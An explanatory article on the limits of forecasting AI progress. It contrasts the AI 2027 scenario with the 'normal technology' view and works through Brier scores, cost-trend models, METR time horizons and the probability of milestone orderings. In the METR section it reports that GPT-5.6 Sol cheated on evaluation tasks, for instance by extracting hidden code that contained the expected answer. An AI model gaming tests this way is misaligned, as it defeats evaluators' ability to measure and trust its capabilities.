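# Limits on predicting the order of AI-driven economic and social change

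## Pace, date, order and effect as separate questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating how the abilities of AI systems will develop, when those systems will reach particular levels, and how they will affect work, output and institutions. AI companies, research institutes, economists and online forecasting communities publish these estimates. Many describe a sequence: AI systems learn to program well, then take over AI research, then transform the wider economy. Such a sequence combines claims that rest on different evidence, so a person can have good grounds for one claim and almost none for another.

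Four questions help to distinguish claims about AI-driven change: how fast a measured quantity is changing (pace), when a given event will happen (date), which of several events will happen first (order), and what will change in jobs, output, prices or institutions once people use the technology (effect).

### The four questions applied to programming

Computer programming is a convenient example because researchers collect figures on it at every stage. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text, can write software. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. SWE-Bench, for instance, consists of faults that people reported in real software projects, and an AI system scores by fixing them. A system's capability is what it can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The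 pace of capability is how many points the best score rises each year.

A milestone is a defined event, such as an AI system passing 90% on the benchmark, and its arrival time is the uncertain date when that happens. Suppose the best system now solves 60% of the problems and scores are rising by 10 points a year. At that pace, a system will reach 90% in three years. If the true pace could be anywhere from 6 to 15 points a year, the wait is between two and five years. We can't do the same calculation for the milestone "an AI system can do a software engineer's whole job", because nobody knows which score on which test corresponds to it.

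Forecasters give a spread of dates but often shorten it to a single year, and it matters which year they pick. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027 and 15% in each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode, the single likeliest year, is 2027. Her median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2029. The distinction caused trouble for Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), whose *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid change. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) and that their medians were somewhat later.

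Order concerns two or more milestones. Three examples are an AI system matching experts on the benchmark, half of all software firms using AI for most of their new code, and the number of employed programmers falling by a tenth. These need not happen in that order. Firms might adopt tools well below expert level if the tools are cheap and somebody checks the output. Employment might fall first, because of a recession or because managers stop hiring in expectation of better tools.

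Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Cheaper software could put programmers out of work, or it could raise demand for software so much that firms hire more of them. The outcome also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology's use among people and firms over time.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage of AI's development and adoption. He uses benchmarks for language models, and uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, for the AI code editors that companies build on those models. He uses surveys for individuals making simple apps with AI, and economic indicators for the economy's later adaptation. A forecaster who has only benchmark results has measured only the first stage.

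### Confidence about one answer and doubt about the next

People who disagree sharply about the future of AI can agree about test scores. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect slow change, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. That November, they and three *AI 2027* authors signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the leading developers' latest technical reports, including SWE-Bench. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

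Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superhuman performance on SWE-Bench would not mean that AI systems can start replacing software engineers, and they expect humans to remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

A forecaster can also change the date without changing the order. Scott Alexander, an *AI 2027* co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI progress driven by AI systems, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team left the story in 2027, the year he still considered most likely. According to the Asterisk statement, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI (systems that do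 virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper) were 2028, 2031 and 2031 at publication, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November. All three still expected the full automation of AI research to set off the acceleration.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay forecasting the world up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, judged its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about social impacts mostly wrong, even in direction. They are his opponents in this debate, but they report that he conceded the point about social impacts. They conclude that, in general, technical capabilities are easier to predict than what society does with them.

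### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Differences in confidence can be checked once forecasters express them as numbers. A probability forecast gives an event a value between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain), such as 0.7, or 70%, for a fall in programmers' employment next year. Testing such forecasts requires many of them, because an event with a 70% chance of happening also has a 30% chance of not happening, so one outcome cannot show the forecast to be right or wrong.

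Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. According to an interview on the Future of Life Institute's website, about 90 of every 100 predictions made with 90% confidence should come true, and about 50 of every 100 made with 50% confidence. The interviewee adds that calibration alone is easy to achieve. If programmers' employment falls in three years out of ten, a forecaster who answers "30%" every year will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which years those will be.

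The Brier score takes in both calibration and the willingness to commit. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. In the invented example below, two forecasters answer the same three questions about a single year. Forecaster A is less confident on questions further removed from capability. Forecaster B expects fast progress and is equally confident on all three questions, including the one about employment.

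| Event | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes 90% on a coding benchmark | Happened (1) | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| More than half of surveyed software firms use AI coding tools | Happened (1) | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Programmers' employment falls by 5% or more | Did not happen (0) | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
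| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.087** | | **0.303** |

B beat A on the first two questions but still finished far behind A, and behind someone who says 50% every time, because squaring the errors makes one confident miss outweigh several confident hits. Three questions are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, and a fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions, since some are easier than others.

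Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and states the probability *q*, her expected score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she claims 95% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to about 0.27.

Checking a forecast requires a resolution, a ruling on whether the event has happened, under rules written in advance. Clear rules tend to define events narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition so watered down that the forecast is little guide to AI's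 impact. A forecast of order needs rules for both milestones, and the milestones people care about most, such as the automation of a profession, are the hardest to write rules for.

### Rival accounts of the sequence

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the automation of AI research comes before the largest changes. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. One of the authors told Lawfare that, in the scenario, AI agents program better than humans in early 2027 and AI research is fully automated by the middle of that year. Some disruption comes sooner, with the market for junior software engineers already in turmoil in late 2026.

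The reason is a feedback loop in which each better AI system shortens the wait for the next. AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier", which compares the speed of research with and without AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

One objection is that AI research also needs computing power, which takes time to build. Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from using computing power more efficiently. If that half became ten times faster and no new chips were added, overall progress would still be five times faster. Sceptics answer that researchers need computing power to find out which new algorithms work. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded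 up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and says it is plausible that the later stages could run up to about five times slower or faster.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else." Their best argument is that much of a researcher's job requires more than abstract reasoning. They took 14 tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six. The others require handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. An AI system that could do all 14 could also do many ordinary jobs, so on their account large parts of the general workforce would be automated before research is.

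They also compare the economic effects of automating research and development (R&D) and automating ordinary work. US labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that private and public R&D accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. They conclude that most of the value lies in automating ordinary work, and they expect AI companies to focus on that.

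They suspect that experiments would hold back OpenBrain's feedback loop. If insight and experiments substitute for each other no more easily than labour and capital do in US manufacturing, the loop dies out before it has made software ten times more efficient. They admit that the evidence on this is poor. Both men have since made career decisions in line with their view. Fortune reported that they were joining Tamay Besiroglu at a startup called Mechanize. Its launch statement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, describes a bet that most of AI's value will come from "automating ordinary labor tasks".

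Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slow part comes after an AI capability exists. They distinguish four stages and see a separate speed limit at each: inventing AI methods, developing products, a person or firm deciding to adopt a product, and diffusion through society. Their main precedent is electricity, which hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains came only after factory owners had redesigned whole plants around the production line. More recently, self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing on roads because mistakes there can kill people, whereas an AI system learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

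Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve. In their view, automated AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* story, would not by itself bring those effects forward. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems improve themselves. They present their account as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

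*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI smarter than humans would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that outcome easy to predict but the date hard to predict, and they decline to give one. The book's online page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could not have written then that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, even though he had foreseen the chain reaction before anyone else.

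They support this with past forecasts. The Metaculus community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. These revisions support their claim that dates are hard to predict, but not their claim that the outcome is easy to predict, which depends on the book's other arguments. The claim about outcomes also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a technology's consequences are the least predictable thing about it.

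The accounts agree most about the near term. The Asterisk statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several of its signatories tried and failed to find a strongly held disagreement about the next few years. They have since begun work on measurements that could show early which of the two futures they describe is happening.

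## Why the pace of technical progress can be forecast

Near-term forecasts of AI capability mostly extend a measured trend into the future. The method is much older than AI forecasting. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of the chip company Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well such trends forecast the costs of 53 technologies and how large the errors become.

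### The cost trends of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly cost figures for 66 technologies, including computer hardware, solar panels, industrial chemicals and household appliances. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Transistors became about 40% cheaper each year, solar modules about 10% and aluminium only about 2%.

Their model uses the natural logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line:

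y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the log of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y_t, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term, n_t, is a random shock with standard deviation K, which is roughly how far a typical year's change is from μ. This model is called a random walk with drift.

In the random walk model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, so shocks have lasting effects. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive than expected, the forecast applies the usual yearly fall to the new, higher price instead of returning to the old trend line. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a fixed line to costs, which treats every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

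They forecast the cost τ years ahead by adding τ times the estimated drift to the latest log cost. They tested this method by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology, they used six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated the exercise, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

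### How the error grows

The forecasts go wrong for two reasons. New shocks keep arriving, and after τ years they have added K²τ to the variance, the average squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited record and repeats any mistake in it every year. With m yearly changes to learn from, the variance of the estimated drift is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

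error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

Take a technology with K = 0.2 and ten years of data (m = 10). For a forecast five years ahead (τ = 5), the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.30. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.55 in log units, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 either way. If the forecast is $100, the actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of falling between $58 and $173. The same technology gives these errors at other distances:

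| Years ahead (τ) | Variance from new shocks | Variance from error in the drift | Standard deviation (log units) | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

New shocks cause most of the forecast error over short horizons. Error in the estimated drift contributes as much as new shocks when the horizon is as long as the historical record, and more when the horizon is longer.

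In the hindcasts, errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple formula treats each year's shock as independent, but an unusually good year for costs tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. In the five-year example, doubling the variance raises the factor from 1.7 to about 2.2.

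The trends for some technologies in the data changed partway through, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the changes were neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. They forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, with about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The same mathematics gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another.

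The study used technologies for which data were available and excluded those without a clear improvement, such as crude oil and nuclear electricity. Its result therefore applies to technologies that are already improving and can't be used to predict which new technologies will start to improve.

An experience curve is a more elaborate method that links cost to cumulative production instead of to the date. For solar modules, each doubling of cumulative production has gone with a fall of about 23% in price. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested such curves on 51 technologies. Even with the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, the curves only slightly outperformed a plain time trend, because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate and so conveys almost the same information as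 the date. The distinction between the two methods matters more to a government considering buying solar panels to bring the price down. An experience curve can estimate the effect of the purchase, provided that production causes the fall in cost, which the correlation alone does not establish.

### Popper's objection

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt that anyone can forecast technological change. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future knowledge.

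Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that forecasting innovation can look like "an oxymoron", since people generally think of innovation as unanticipated. Their results suggest a reply to Popper, which is that forecasters can use a trend to estimate how fast a cost will fall without specifying the inventions that will lower it. For example, someone can extend the price trend for solar modules without knowing what the next manufacturing process will be. Each technology in the study had its own history of causes, but Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts without using that information.

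Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, so his argument did not exclude all social prediction. A forecast based on a cost trend is a prediction of this kind, on the condition that whatever has been driving progress continues.

The reply rests on past success, since Farmer and Lafond offer no theory of why the rates are so steady or why they differ so much between technologies. It also works best for quantities that depend on many separate improvements, because a delay to one has little effect on the total. Popper's objection still applies to an event that depends on a single discovery. This is one reason a forecaster can be fairly confident about next year's benchmark scores but unsure when AI systems will gain an ability that no existing method provides.

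### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

Individual benchmarks make poor long-run measures because AI systems eventually solve nearly all the problems in them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing AI systems over time. Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before that date. In September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to give the uncertainty estimates a sounder basis.

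In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That was higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Two more years at 14 or 15 points a year would bring the best score to between 202 and 204, which is a narrow range, although the points have no everyday meaning.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a system should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

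METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p equals one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person little more than one hour.

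A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long an AI system works alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that a system can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times come to each task new, as a freelancer would, and take longer than someone who knows the project. One of the main researchers behind the original work wrote in a January post on the measure's limits that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

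### What the choice of years does to a forecast

METR (2026) published a revised set of 228 tasks in January and calculated how long the time horizon takes to double. The doubling time depended on the starting year. The table uses each doubling time to forecast the horizon two years ahead, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and gives the result in 40-hour weeks of human work.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Forecast time horizon |
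|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times | 160 hours (4 weeks) |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | 575 hours (14 weeks) |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 302 times | 3,600 hours (91 weeks) |

The largest forecast is 23 times the smallest, although they all use the same measure and start from the same system. For the same date, they range from a project lasting a month to one lasting nearly two years. The forecasts differ less about when AI systems will be able to do tasks of a given length. Going from 12-hour tasks to four-week tasks (160 working hours) takes about 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. The difference in rates therefore adds about a year of uncertainty about when four-week tasks will arrive.

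Farmer and Lafond's formula helps explain why it is hard to choose how many years of data to use. In January 2026, the trend since 2024 rested on two years of data. In a forecast two years ahead based on that trend, error in the estimated rate adds as much variance as all the new shocks together. Seven years of data would cut that part of the variance by more than two thirds, but only if the underlying rate stayed the same throughout. In their study, errors kept shrinking as the records got longer, up to 16 years, so most of those technologies had fairly stable rates. If AI progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch's index also suggests, including the earlier years makes a forecast too slow.

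AI is also improving unusually fast. Even at METR's slowest rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. In their data, faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Their figures measure costs rather than time horizons, so they don't apply directly to AI, but they give no reason to expect AI forecasts to be unusually precise.

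METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the tasks it uses as well as the years it covers. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

A straight trend in the time horizon may not represent steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, AI systems crossed this easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude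 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. Some of the growth in that period may therefore have taken less improvement than it appears.

### When the trend changes

A trend forecast assumes that the process behind the trend stays much the same. AI may break that assumption because AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone who extended Anthropic's old trend in October 2025 would have predicted about half of the following year's progress.

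METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, along with several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast. Readers cannot examine the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful before publication. The finding is a good reason to widen the range of a forecast, but one year at one company is weak evidence for a new long-run rate.

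### When the tests run out

METR's time horizon measurements have become less reliable as AI systems have improved. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

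Because there are so few long tasks, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on statistical choices. In a March analysis, METR (2026) calculated what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical performance was better. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length than the steeper curve without those failures. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private reduced the figure to about 7 hours.

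METR had also corrected a mistake in its model that month, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table above predate that correction, so the shorter ones are probably a little too short. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these calculations and can often change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

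The clearest failure came in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
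|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, so this one scoring decision affects the result as much as the choice of starting year affects a two-year forecast. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That may well have been the best available judgement, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result is not an independent test of the trend.

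METR has since changed its tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

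The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He bases this partly on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is just below the 50% success rate METR uses to define the time horizon, and the tasks are much shorter than even the 11.3 hours METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

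These figures strongly support Naam's point about the level of ability, but they also show rapid improvement, since the success rate in March was only 23%. Success varied widely with the type of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring an AI system's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished systems.

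## Why order is harder to forecast than pace

Delays to single improvements tend to average out in a trend forecast. But a forecast of order compares the dates of particular events, so a one-year delay to a single event can reverse the order, even if overall progress runs at the expected pace.

### Two milestones

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI system to run a large software project alone in eight years and a robot to do ordinary household plumbing in ten. The first might depend on a better way of checking code, and the second on a robot hand that survives hot water. Suppose also that each arrival time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one year. Each milestone then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within a year of its expected date.

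To find the chance that A comes first, subtract A's arrival time from B's. A comes first whenever the difference is positive. The average difference is the expected gap, d, which is two years here. If the delays are independent, so that news about one tells the forecaster nothing about the other, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. This gives:

chance that A comes first = Φ(d / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

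Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two arrival times, and Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. In the example, the difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 years. The two-year gap is 1.41 times that, and Φ(1.41) is 92%.

Labo (2024) proves an equivalent formula in *Rank Distributions for Independent Normals with a Single Outlier*. Louis Thurstone introduced the underlying model about a century ago to describe human preferences, with each option having a normally distributed value instead of a date.

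The chance that A comes first depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the delays. If each delay had a standard deviation of three years instead of one, the same two-year gap would give A only a 68% chance of coming first.

League tables have the same problem. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that an estimated ranking can differ from the true one, particularly when the true values are close together. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for measuring this uncertainty, gives an example from PISA, an international test of school pupils. The United Kingdom ranked 13th in mathematics, but the range for its true rank, with about 95% confidence, was 7th to 23rd. The ranks at the top and bottom of the table were much more certain.

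### Shared and event-specific uncertainty

The delays in the example create event-specific uncertainty, which is doubt about delays that affect one milestone but not the other. Forecasters also face shared uncertainty, which is doubt about something that moves all the arrival times together. A worldwide chip shortage, for instance, might delay both milestones by the same number of years, and that delay cancels when the forecaster subtracts one arrival time from the other.

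Shared uncertainty can therefore make dates very uncertain without affecting the order. Suppose the forecaster adds a shared delay with a standard deviation of three years. Each arrival time now has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 years. The 95% range for milestone A runs from about 2 to 14 years from now, but the chance that A comes first is still 92%.

This makes it risky to infer an order from two separately published forecasts. Someone who treated the two wide ranges as independent would put the chance that A comes first at 67%. The correct figure depends on how much of the uncertainty the two milestones share, which most published date ranges don't include.

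Doubt about the pace of AI progress works a little differently, because a change of pace multiplies the waits instead of adding to them. Let s be the pace relative to today's, so that s = 2 means twice as fast. The two arrival times, in years from now, are:

T_A = 8/s + e_A

T_B = 10/s + e_B

The terms e_A and e_B are the event-specific delays, which are negative if a milestone arrives early. Without them, A would come first at any pace, because 8/s is always smaller than 10/s, so a forecaster could be certain of the order without knowing how fast AI will progress. Once the delays are included, the order also depends on pace, because a faster pace narrows the gap between 8/s and 10/s.

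### What faster progress does to the order

If progress doubles in speed, the expected waits fall from eight and ten years to four and five, and the gap halves to one year. If the delays still have a standard deviation of one year each, the chance that A comes first falls to Φ(1/1.41), or 76%. Another doubling cuts the gap to six months and the chance to 64%.

| Pace | A expected in | B expected in | Gap | A first, if delays stay the same | A first, if delays shrink in proportion |
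|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years | 92% | 92% |
| Twice as fast | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 76% | 92% |
| Four times as fast | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months | 64% | 92% |

At four times today's pace, if the delays stay the same, there is a 99% chance that both milestones arrive within five years, but the forecaster has little idea which will come first. At today's pace, she can be fairly sure of the order, but there is less than a 1% chance that both arrive within five years.

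A forecaster who doesn't know the pace has to average over the possible paces. If she thinks the three paces in the table are equally likely and the delays stay the same, her probability that A comes first is 77%.

These falls depend on the assumption that delays do not shrink as progress speeds up. That is reasonable for delays caused by a court case, a building permit or a safety trial of fixed length, but less reasonable for those caused by a hard research problem, which faster research would also shorten. If all the delays shrink in proportion to the gap, the chance stays at 92% however fast progress becomes. If they shrink by a larger proportion, the order becomes easier to predict.

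Farmer and Lafond's cost data give some support to a middle position for delays that arise within technical progress itself. Technologies that improved twice as fast typically had yearly shocks almost twice as large. Under their random-walk model, doubling the pace would then halve the wait for a milestone but shrink the delay only to about 70%, because accumulated shocks grow with the square root of time. The chance that A comes first would fall from 92% to 84% after one doubling and to 76% after two. The data compare different technologies, so they are only weak evidence about what happens when a single technology speeds up.

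### Five milestones

Each extra milestone adds more ways for a forecast of order to be wrong. Two milestones have two possible orders, three have six and five have 120. A random guess at the order of five milestones would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

The chance of a particular order has a simple formula if each milestone has an exponential waiting time, meaning that the wait is just as likely to end next month however long it has already lasted. Each milestone has a rate, r, equal to one divided by its average wait in years, so an average wait of four years gives a rate of 0.25.

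*Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (2026) uses such a race to model the finishing order in poker tournaments, and its proof has two steps. The chance that a given competitor finishes first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Because the waits are memoryless, the competitors who remain then start a fresh race with the same rates as before. Repeating this until nobody is left gives the chance of the whole order:

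P(1, 2, …, n) = r₁/(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) × r₂/(r₂ + … + r_n) × … × r_n/r_n

Suppose five milestones have average waits of one, two, three, four and five years. The most likely order runs from the shortest average wait to the longest. The table shows the chance that each milestone comes next, given that the earlier ones have arrived in that order.

| Place | Average wait | Rate | Sum of remaining rates | Chance of coming next |
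|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1.00 | 2.28 | 44% |
| Second | 2 years | 0.50 | 1.28 | 39% |
| Third | 3 years | 0.33 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Fourth | 4 years | 0.25 | 0.45 | 56% |
| Fifth | 5 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 4.0% chance that the forecaster's best guess at the full order is right, even though she knows every average wait exactly. That is nearly five times the chance of a random guess. She can do much better when comparing only two milestones. The one with an average wait of one year has an 83% chance of arriving before the one with an average wait of five years. Even the closest pair, with average waits of four and five years, has a 56% chance of arriving in the expected order.

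Speeding everything up by the same factor doesn't change these figures. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that, in the same formula, multiplying all the rates by a constant leaves the chance of every order unchanged. Doubling every rate halves both the delays and the average waits, so this is the case in which delays shrink in proportion.

The exponential assumption gives each wait a wide distribution, with a standard deviation as large as its average. The milestone with an average wait of five years has an 18% chance of arriving within one year and a 14% chance of taking more than ten. Many forecasters would claim to know the timing more precisely. Labo also gives a formula for narrower distributions, in which each milestone needs several exponential steps in a row. With four steps per milestone and the same average waits, each standard deviation is half the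 average, and the chance of the most likely order rises from 4% to about 14%.

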